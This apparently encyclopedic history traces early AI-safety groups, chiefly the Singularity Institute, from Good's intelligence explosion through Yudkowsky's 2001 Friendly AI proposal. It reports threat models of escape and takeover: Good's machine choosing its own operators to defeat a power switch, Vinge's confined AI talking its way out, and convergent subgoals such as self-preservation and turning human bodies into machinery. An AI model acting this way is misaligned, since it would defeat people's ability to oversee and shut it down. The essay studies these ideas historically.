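# The First Organisations to Campaign for Safe Artificial Intelligence, 2000–2010

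## The ideas and groups that existed before 2000

Between 2000 and 2010 a few small non-profit organisations, mostly in the United States and Britain, campaigned for safe artificial intelligence. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, rather than one task such as playing chess. Nobody had built an AGI, but the organisations argued that someone eventually would, that it might soon become more capable than its makers, and that it would then act on whatever goals it had, so people should work out those goals beforehand. The most important of these groups was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005.

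Most of the argument for campaigning for safe artificial intelligence predated 2000. A British statistician published its core in 1965, and technology enthusiasts debated it on a mailing list for much of the 1990s.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. He gave talks on thinking machines in October 1962 and January 1963 and revised the text until May 1964, according to his own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. The resulting paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

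Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design one better still. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the passage but omits this condition.

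Most of this follows from the definition, but how far and how fast the machines would improve does not. Suppose the easy improvements run out, so that the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the next gain is 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements never stop, yet no machine is ever more than about 22 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires the gains to hold up from one generation to the next and each generation to arrive quickly. The famous passage gives no argument for either condition.

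In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that it did not. In the route he described, engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably then match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead. He guessed the date would be 1978.

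The Singularity Institute later used the term "seed AI" for a program that starts below human ability and repeatedly improves its own design. In Good's route, by contrast, people bring the machine up to the level of a genius before it takes over the design work.

Good thought about the machine's goals as well as its powers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline by the Singularity Institute's then director, quotes a 1959 report in which Good expected the explosion to end in either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings", he wrote of the machines. In 1970 he explained why a power switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, pick older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted people to watch the machines'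 "motivation", as they do with politicians, and proposed starting an association to consider the matter. The Singularity Institute, founded thirty years later, was roughly such an association. Good does not explain in these passages how to give a machine an aim.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, named the idea "the Singularity", and the Institute took its name from his term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used the term for the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which existing models of the future would stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a coming "singularity" decades earlier, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress that kept getting faster.

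Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Extrapolating from that trend, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the change could come quickly. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left animals, perhaps "in the blink of an eye". Later writers used the term hard takeoff for an intelligence explosion too fast for people to react while it happened.

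He also described evidence that would count against his view. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could no longer manage the complexity of the designs.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity or make it safe. He thought a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else gained the advantage. He thought physical confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that led the masters to open the door.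 He also argued that built-in rules, such as the Three Laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted machine.

That last argument assumes that several builders are in a close race, and that safety means restraining a machine that would otherwise act differently. It does not apply to a machine whose own aims are benign, which is what Good had called for in 1959.

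Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer approach. He ended unsure, because enhanced individuals might form a "rather sinister elite" and a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one with evolution's "fang and talon" at its core. He wrote that people could still set the initial conditions but, as with an avalanche, might not know which nudge was right.

### The Extropians

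Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, for example by living much longer or becoming more intelligent. In the 1990s the most vocal were the Extropians, led by Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". The Observer (1995) put the group on its cover and described computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into a flat in Culver City.

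The group's politics mattered to its members. In October 1997 Nick Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, told the mailing list that Extropians were transhumanists who also favoured something like anarcho-capitalism, a society without a state. More objected that the principles had never included even libertarianism as a defining idea. In his reply, Bostrom (1997) called his description confused and apologised. More was right about the principles, but The Observer's reporter had met many libertarians in the group.

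The Extropians were a small but well-connected group. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, says the magazine *Extropy* had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. It also names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the well-known people behind the movement. Extropy Institute's *Support our future* lists conferences from 1994 onwards.

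The e-mail list had the longest influence. It opened in 1991, and Muehlhauser credits it with hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public. Yudkowsky met Brian and Sabine Atkins on the list, and the three founded the Singularity Institute. It is hard to establish how much each of them took from the list, because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private.

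### The Foresight Institute and its guidelines

A second group had tried to make a technology safe before it existed. In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom with tiny "assemblers". Some assemblers would be able to copy themselves. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem.

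In the same year Drexler and Christine Peterson started the Foresight Institute in California. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes its purpose as "to help prepare society for anticipated advanced technologies". Drexler was also concerned about AI, and according to Vinge, he argued that people could confine superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and then examine and safely use their results.

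The institute's best-known attempt at prevention was the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology*, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Under the guidelines, developers should never build an artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. One way to meet this rule was to make each device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that an escaped device would stop working. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve, and recommended limits on proliferation and a way to trace replicating systems.

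Guidelines of this kind have no legal force and work only if developers adopt them. These were written in the hope that developers would do so before commercial habits became fixed. The Singularity Institute took them as a model for its own guidelines on AI. The analogy is imperfect, because an engineer can test whether a replicator dies without its vitamin, but in 2000 nobody knew of a comparable test for a machine's goals.

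### What academic AI was doing

Around 2000, university researchers worked on separate tasks, such as speech recognition, computer vision, planning and learning patterns from data. Statistical methods were gaining ground, and the commercial boom in expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's rules, had collapsed about a decade before. The field's most famous success was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue searched through chess positions and scored them with a formula that its programmers had written and tuned. Any goal it had was in that formula, which the programmers could change, so the question of what goals a machine might have after redesigning itself did not apply to such a program.

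Old forecasts had also made the subject embarrassing. The magazine reporter Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would then educate itself to genius level within months. The latest date in that forecast was 1978, the same year as Good's guess. In 1993 Vinge felt he had to give firm dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

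Disbelief in thinking machines is a weaker explanation. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines generally agreed that minds need not be biological, and that most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. The workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", so sceptics had probably stayed away. But some of the researchers who took the prospect most seriously were calm about it. Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to succeed humanity. Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

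### Joy's essay

Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. He traced his unease about new technologies to the autumn of 1998, when Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy read a draft of Kurzweil's next book, which quoted a passage arguing that people might become so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. When he turned the page, he discovered that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the passage.

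Joy's central claim is that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology are dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons are not, because a bomb explodes only once, while robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnological devices can copy themselves. Nuclear weapons also needed rare materials and protected information, while the newer technologies might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought an intelligent robot possible by then.

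Joy considered colonising space, but that would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who went. He also considered defensive shields, including Drexler's proposed immune system for the biosphere, but these could attack what they were meant to protect. That left relinquishment, which meant choosing not to develop a dangerous technology at all. As precedents he cited the United States' abandonment of biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical arms. He admitted that verification would be much harder this time, because the new technologies were commercial and inspectors would need access to company secrets. He thought scientists would also have to take something like a Hippocratic oath and be willing to blow the whistle.

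Vinge had already argued that the kind of ban Joy proposed could not hold, and the new organisations debated relinquishment for years. Joy considered robots dangerous because they could multiply, compete with people and make people dependent on them. Apart from a footnote on Asimov's Three Laws, he hardly discussed whether their makers could give them better goals.

Joy's article did cause alarm, at least among people who followed technology. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that July that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and mentioned a CNN interview and forums of the Aspen Institute. In November the magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people, as Kilty (2000) noted in *Bill Joy's Fears* before criticising the essay point by point. These reactions show that the article drew attention, but not that it changed research or policy.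 Joy complained that people who knew the dangers told him his worries were nothing new.

### The organisations

The table lists the main groups in order of founding. The Extropy Institute's date is approximate; *The Subculture*, an online history, gives 1990. Its purpose is taken from the institute's *New Mission Statement and Information*. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) is the source for the Singularity Institute's aim. It was published a decade after the institute was founded, and the founders had begun with a different aim.

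| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Place | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | K. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson | California | To help prepare society for anticipated advanced technologies, above all nanotechnology |
| Extropy Institute | About 1990 | Max More, Tom Morrow | California | To develop ideas about using technology to improve the future, and to bring them to the public |
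| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | International, mainly online | To promote the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities |
| Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Atlanta; San Francisco by 2010 | In 2010: to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion |
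| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | To study large questions about humanity and its prospects |

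## How the Singularity Institute was founded and how its aims changed

The Singularity Institute began as a proposal in a long document that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, published on the web on 1 January 2000. He belonged to a small circle of "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. In March 1999 he had opened a mailing list for them, and its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described their common interest as reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible". The e-mail introducing the 2000 document, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, set a target date of 2010.

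### "The Plan to Singularity"

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected armies to use it for weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and he thought only a mind more capable than any human could reliably prevent this. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He set a deadline of 2010 for finishing the work and preferred 2005, but said neither was the most likely date.

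He estimated when each technology would appear if work on it continued at its current pace and none of the others appeared first. He put nanotechnology at 2010 or a little earlier, AI at 2020, and "uploading", the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. On these estimates, nanotechnological weapons would appear about ten years before AI. He thought that a determined effort could close that gap, because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, but that no effort could bring uploading forward by thirty years.

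Where Bill Joy proposed relinquishment three months later, Yudkowsky wanted to win the race.

The weak point of Yudkowsky's argument is its dates, which he called his best guesses. He expected nanotechnology before 2015, the date Drexler had forecast, because of recent laboratory news and large investments. He also admitted that he found it hard to picture the steps from the first nanotechnology to a world war. By 2010 nobody had built a machine of the kind he feared. If he had expected nanotechnology to be several decades away, his own reasoning would have given little reason to hurry, and there would have been time to study what goals an AI should have.

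He also explained that he compared courses of action by giving every possible future a value, estimating how likely each future was under each action, multiplying the two and adding up the results. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity, while for another the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If the Singularity is worth 1, the war minus L and everything else 0, the first action scores 0.5 − 0.3L and the second 0.45 − 0.2L. The second is therefore better if the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

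The example has a single entry for the Singularity. Yudkowsky did consider that some kinds might be better than others, for instance that minds that began as human might turn out nicer than minds that began as programs. He doubted it, and argued that a fight between the supporters of each kind would mainly make the war more likely. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote of the kind of Singularity people would get. Much of the institute's later work in effect splits that entry into a Singularity with a benevolent machine and one with a machine indifferent to people, which is about as bad as the war.

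Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one team to write, so he proposed to give away the core of an AI program, as volunteers had done with the Linux operating system. Companies would add modules for their own purposes, such as analysing cash flow. The first selling point would be cheaper software, because the AI would help programmers find bugs. An industry would grow up around the program, and the industry's profits would pay for improvements. He modelled the program on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb and did well at a strategy game and at designing chips.

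A research team would then draw on the industry's progress to build a seed AI. It would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps a couple of million dollars, and run the program. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff once the program neared human ability. The program would then invent nanotechnology, probably within days, and release tiny machines to disable nuclear weapons before anyone outside the project knew. He wrote that these machines would keep "the newborn Mind safe from humanity", but he did not discuss protecting people from the mind in this passage.

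The plan depended on who heard about it. He wrote that the easiest path needed "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", sympathetic programmers, company heads who did not mind using AI, no interference from politicians and no television fad. He thought the project probably could not stay that quiet. If a government regulated AI, he proposed to oppose the rules or evade them by moving the project to Australia or China or by having volunteers contribute anonymously under encryption. He considered a complete and enforceable ban unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue.

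His objection to politics extended to his own proposed institute. He described a nightmare scenario in which the team had a working seed AI and the board of directors lost its nerve, or demanded that the programmers build in something like Asimov's Three Laws. He thought choosing the machine's goals was an engineering question, and that the person who knew most about the AI should decide it. He reasoned that if a board could vote on the goals, a government or a television commentator could claim the same right. He wanted the institute to publish its accounts and source code so that the engineers could leave and start again elsewhere.

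This arrangement protects the project from outsiders who misunderstand it, but not from engineers who are wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that the engineers might make mistakes, but thought politics would lead to worse ones. He was satisfied that someone who understood the AI well was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". The argument works if the dangerous errors are obvious to an expert, and within a few years Yudkowsky no longer thought they were.

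Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would start the work and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years, with him programming the AI and a second programmer working on a new programming language. He thought that with between $100 million and $1 billion the institute should definitely reach the Singularity. He did not want to be its founder because he thought he lacked the personality for it, so he asked readers to suggest someone.

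### The founding and the first projects

Yudkowsky founded the institute in Atlanta in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The sources disagree about the day. A 2005 blog post titled *Yudkowsky*, which is a copy of that year's Wikipedia article on the institute, gives 22 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July and names all three founders. The later date is better supported, because the timeline quotes the institute's own web page, which gives it as the day of incorporation.

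The founders dropped much of the plan within weeks. On 1 September Yudkowsky marked large parts of it as obsolete and explained in a note that the institute no longer intended to publish its code and might not need an AI industry at all. Instead, a private team would design the seed AI in three stages. The main reason he gave was that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He did not mention in the note the danger of publishing such a program. If the problem proved harder than expected, he would go back to the original plan.

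The institute still aimed to build a superintelligence. In September 2000 the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More asked whether it meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins, writing as a director of the institute, quoted the reply approvingly and added that another group was already handling publicity and conferences.

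In April 2001 the institute received tax-exempt status as a public charity, so American donors could deduct their gifts from taxable income. The announcement, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave two aims. The institute was studying "Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky described as goal architectures for benevolence, and was starting to recommend it to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass human level.

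One part of the old plan did go ahead, a new programming language called Flare that Yudkowsky had proposed. Most languages keep a program's text and its data in separate forms, but Flare would use a common format for both, to which people or other programs could attach notes. He thought this would help a machine read and improve its own code. He had also recommended Flare as an early project because it was the easiest part of the plan to explain and hand over, and a young organisation needed a success.

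The institute launched Flare, its programming language project, on 23 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. The plan allowed six months to a year for a first public version, though Yudkowsky had called all such figures wild guesses. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the institute quietly shelved the work in less than a year because it had concluded that inventing a language for the task "reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003, and both accounts can be right if the work stopped some time before the project formally ended. By 2005 the institute expected to write its AI in an ordinary language, C++ or Java.

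### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky also changed his view of AI in the same years. Until then he had relied on an argument that seemed to make the machine's goals unimportant. He reasoned that if there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence will discover them, as it will discover other truths, and act on them. If there are none, nothing is worth more than anything else, and a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one. In both cases people lose nothing by building it, so they should build it soon.

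Both halves of the argument have a gap. A machine might work out exactly what people mean by "right" and have no motive to do it, just as a historian can understand a religion without practising it. And if there are no moral facts beyond what people care about, people still have good reason to keep a machine from destroying what they value. The argument overlooks the possibility that human values matter to humans while a very intelligent machine pursues something else.

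Yudkowsky described how he gave up the argument in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an essay of September 2008. He wrote about his earlier self, "Eliezer2001", as though about another person. Eliezer2001 admitted that a different scenario was becoming more probable, but he never said outright that he had been wrong and kept finding new justifications for his existing plan. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening* says that he recognised his mistakes when he imagined "an optimization process", meaning anything that steers events towards some outcomes rather than others. Natural selection is one, and it produces eyes and wings without having a conscience. Thinking of a superintelligence this way removes the assumption that it will resemble a wise person, and leaves the question of which outcomes it steers towards.

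The essay is Yudkowsky's recollection seven years later, and he warned in it that memory fades. He also used it to argue that people should give in to the evidence quickly, which may have led him to make his earlier self look more stubborn than he was. But documents from the time do show a gradual change. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal published in June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a future AI's actions would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and he counted an unfriendly AI among the existential risks. The 2005 Wikipedia article highlights his emphasis there that an AI would have no empathy unless its programmers put it in. That is already far from the idea of a machine that is moral by nature, yet in April 2001 he was still announcing that the institute would implement the Singularity directly.

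By Yudkowsky's later account, he was working on friendliness in 2001 but had not abandoned the old plan, so there is no contradiction. Timelines dates the whole change to 2000–2003. Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and to be wary of what he wrote in 2002 and 2003.

The change weakened Yudkowsky's case for speed. In "The Plan to Singularity" he had written that a superintelligence would stop 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year. If any superintelligence would be good, or if nothing mattered, delay had no benefit that could justify those deaths, and the danger of nanotechnological war was another reason to hurry. But if a machine with the wrong goals might kill everyone, delay could save lives. The world then had about six billion people, so 55 million deaths equalled the expected deaths from an extinction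 risk of a little under 1 per cent. A year spent on the machine's goals would be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than that, even counting only people then alive.

According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the institute hired its second full-time employee, the executive director Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. Until then the institute's thinking about AI was largely Yudkowsky's own, so his change of mind was in practice the institute's. He still wanted to build the AI. In April 2003 he wrote to a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and in June 2004 the institute published a job description for a seed AI programmer.

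### The mission statements

The Singularity Institute changed its stated main purpose twice in its first ten years. Timelines quotes the statements from the institute's Form 990, the yearly tax return on which American charities report their purpose.

| Tax years | Stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | To develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", to support new research, and to build a research community working on AGI and on safe and Friendly AI |
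| 2010–2012 | To develop "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to support new research and a community working on safe AGI, and to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |

The statement for 2000–2006 describes an AI that the institute meant to build itself. "Friendly", with its capital letter, is already Yudkowsky's technical term for an AI whose own goals lead it to benefit people. This is the best evidence that the institute cared about an AI's goals from the start, but it does not show what the founders had in mind in July 2000. A charity files its return after the year has ended, so the wording on the return for 2000 probably dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky was finishing his book on the subject.

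In 2007 the institute expanded its mission to include supporting other researchers, and it listed AGI and safe AI as two subjects for them to work on. Read literally, this allowed the institute to support work towards AGI whether or not the work concerned safety. The change may have been because Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build an AGI, became the institute's director of research that year. In 2008 the institute helped to fund the start of OpenCog, his open-source AI project. On paper, the institute was more committed to building AGI in 2007 than in 2000, because its aim was no longer limited to building its own Friendly AI.

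The 2010 statement reversed this. The institute now proposed to develop the theory of a safe AI, without promising to build it, and the research community was to work only on safe AGI. The last clause, on humanity's survival, made reducing the risk from any future technology an aim in its own right. Goertzel stepped down as director of research the same year, after the institute had given OpenCog a lower priority. In line with the new wording, the institute's 2011 plan called for researchers to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory and to estimate current levels of AI risk, including the prospects for AGI and how an intelligence explosion might happen. From 2013 the mission allowed for building a superhuman intelligence only "as necessary".

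The statements on the institute's tax forms are weak evidence of its daily work. Their wording stayed the same from 2000 to 2006, although Flare ended and Yudkowsky changed his mind during those years, so they lagged behind events. They still help establish the order of the changes, because nobody could rewrite them later to make a better story.

### Did the institute turn to safety in 2005?

The Singularity Institute's original aim was to speed up AI. A common summary says that Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 for this purpose and that it turned to the risks in 2005. The Singularitarians wanted the Singularity as fast as possible, and the plan was a schedule for reaching it. In September 2000 Yudkowsky said without qualification that the institute existed to build the superintelligence. As late as April 2004, a blog, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), copied the institute's description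 of itself as a charity "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

Yudkowsky wanted AI to be built early because he thought nanotechnology would otherwise destroy the human race, so the institute was trying to prevent extinction from the beginning. For about the first year, its founders saw AI mainly as the remedy. They gradually came to see AI itself as a danger, and *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, already discussed it as a serious problem.

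The date of 2005 is therefore about four years too late for the concern and about two years too late for the change of mind. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived, and people looking back may have confused the move with the change of ideas. The institute also talked about risk more publicly that year. According to Timelines, it gave presentations on AI and existential risk at Stanford and to two other organisations, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. So 2005 is a fair date for when the institute began to press the argument on a wider audience.

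Some accounts wrongly attribute the institute's later aims to its founders in 2000. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of that year's Wikipedia article, says they set out "to develop safe artificial intelligence software" and to raise awareness of AI's dangers and benefits. In 2000, however, Yudkowsky thought people could not afford to be picky about the kind of Singularity they got. The Wikipedia description is close to the institute's stated aims by 2011. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator, likewise gave the institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating AI.

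In late 2005 the Singularity Institute still aimed to develop a theory of Friendly AI and then turn it into working software. Its supporters argued that a reliably altruistic AI would do more against disease and poverty than any other project. The institute did not replace its promise to build an AI with a promise to develop a theory until its 2010 mission statement.

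## Friendly AI: the goal system proposed in 2001

In its first mission statement, the institute promised a "Friendly" AI, and Yudkowsky explained the term in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, recalled that in September 2000 he had interrupted a long paper on programming a mind to write a small one on friendliness. Eight months later the small paper was more than twice as long as the rest of the large one. The institute circulated a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for comment on 18 April 2001 and launched version 1.0 on 15 June. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

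The book was also the background to the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the institute's short list of recommendations to people building AIs. The *Guidelines* recommended design features that developers might soon need, so that later improvements would still fit. The book has diagrams and calculations but no program. It describes the goals an AI should have and how the AI should change them.

### What counts as Friendly

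Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them, by AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour, so the AI need not feel anything like friendship. It also applies however far an AI advances past that point, so a programmer cannot rely on the AI staying less intelligent than people or believing something false. Such safeguards stop working once the AI outgrows them.

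Yudkowsky asked designers to be cautious in the way a bridge engineer is. A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy lorries. Similarly, a cautious forecaster might expect AI to improve slowly and people to be able to switch it off, but a cautious designer has to assume a hard takeoff within weeks or hours, an AI that could hide its thoughts if it tried, and programmers who have made fundamental philosophical mistakes. He admitted that an engineer can always add such assumptions until the problem becomes impossible, but he thought many of these precautions would take little effort.

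Yudkowsky briefly summarised the aims of a Friendly AI as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He meant this for human readers and did not expect an AI to understand it. His working assumption was "volition-based Friendliness", in which the AI avoids doing to people what they do not want done, tries to prevent such things from happening, and tries to fulfil people's requests. On this view death is bad only if the person does not want to die. Letting each person decide what is good settles many disputes, but not all. Yudkowsky discussed a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a citizen who goes mad and is too damaged to authorise help. He wondered, among other things, whether the citizen could have given permission in advance.

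Eliezer Yudkowsky spent little of *Creating Friendly AI* on listing right decisions, which he called Friendship content, because he thought this was the easier part. The other parts were acquisition, the ability to learn what is Friendly, and structure, which makes the AI want to learn it. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest problem in absolute terms, but that anyone who built a dangerously intelligent AI would already have solved the general problem of learning. The desire to learn about friendliness would not come with intelligence, so he put most of his effort into structure. If the AI wanted to find and repair errors in its own goals, the programmers would not have to get everything they told it right.

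### Selfishness and rebellion as evolved traits

Much of the first half of *Creating Friendly AI* argues against imagining AIs as people. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture someone punching a young AI on the nose. When a person is punched, their blood races and their hands form fists. The AI might only note that a fist had hit its nose and that it had better not stand there next time. If it knew more about people, it might ask whether the punch had been necessary. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant harm, that the attacker regarded it as a single target, and that a counter-punch would deter people in future. People do not have to reason this out, because evolution built the reaction into them.

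Yudkowsky explained selfishness in the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals revolve around themselves, but a mind can have goals without being self-centred. An AI whose goal is other people's welfare might regard its own hardware as useful, much as a person regards a computer, without caring about it for its own sake. He stressed that such an AI would have no selfish side to suppress.

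Self-serving beliefs have a similar origin. Yudkowsky imagined four equally able people competing to be chief of a tribe of hunter-gatherers. One admits to wanting the perks, and nobody supports him. Another makes the weak promise to do as well as anyone else. A third lies about her superior ability, and the others may detect the lie. The fourth honestly but wrongly believes that he would be the best chief, so he can make large promises sincerely. Over many generations, this favours people who overestimate themselves. Resentment of low status and the urge to overthrow a chief were also advantageous in tribes where politics decided who got food and mates. Programmers do not automatically give an AI any of these traits.

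A common objection was that a selfish or vengeful habit might be useful, so the AI would adopt it as an instinct. Yudkowsky replied that instincts suit brains whose cells fire about 200 times a second and cannot follow a long chain of reasoning in an emergency. A computer running at billions of steps a second can recheck its reasons each time with almost no delay. An instinct to retaliate might make the AI 0.01 per cent faster, or perhaps 1 per cent, but it would also make the AI retaliate when that damaged its real goals.

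The argument convincingly answers the fear that any intelligent machine must resent its makers. It is weaker if programmers breed AIs by letting programs compete, because competition could bring selfishness back. Yudkowsky replied that selfishness would bring no advantage if breeders tested each program separately on mental tasks, but this depends on breeders choosing such tests.

An AI could also kill everyone without being selfish or resentful. Yudkowsky called some subgoals convergent because they are useful for almost any open-ended supergoal. An AI that wants to achieve as much as possible of nearly anything has a reason to become more effective, to keep its present goals, and to turn all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers or machinery. The gain from using human bodies might be tiny, but an AI that put no value on people would have no reason to spare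 them. Yudkowsky did not think convergent subgoals were a "killer problem", because a Friendly AI would value them only as far as they served Friendliness. He regarded them as the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence was Friendly. His argument about evolution makes malice an unlikely danger, but people's safety would still depend on the AI's supergoal.

### How subgoals get their value

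In the proposed design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. Everything else, including the AI's own improvement, is valued because the AI predicts that it will lead to more Friendliness. In Yudkowsky's numerical example, a goal is worth 14.81 and an event has an 83 per cent chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If new information lowers the goal's value to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35. The AI chooses between actions by weighing the value and probability of their outcomes, as Yudkowsky had done for his own choices in "The Plan to Singularity".

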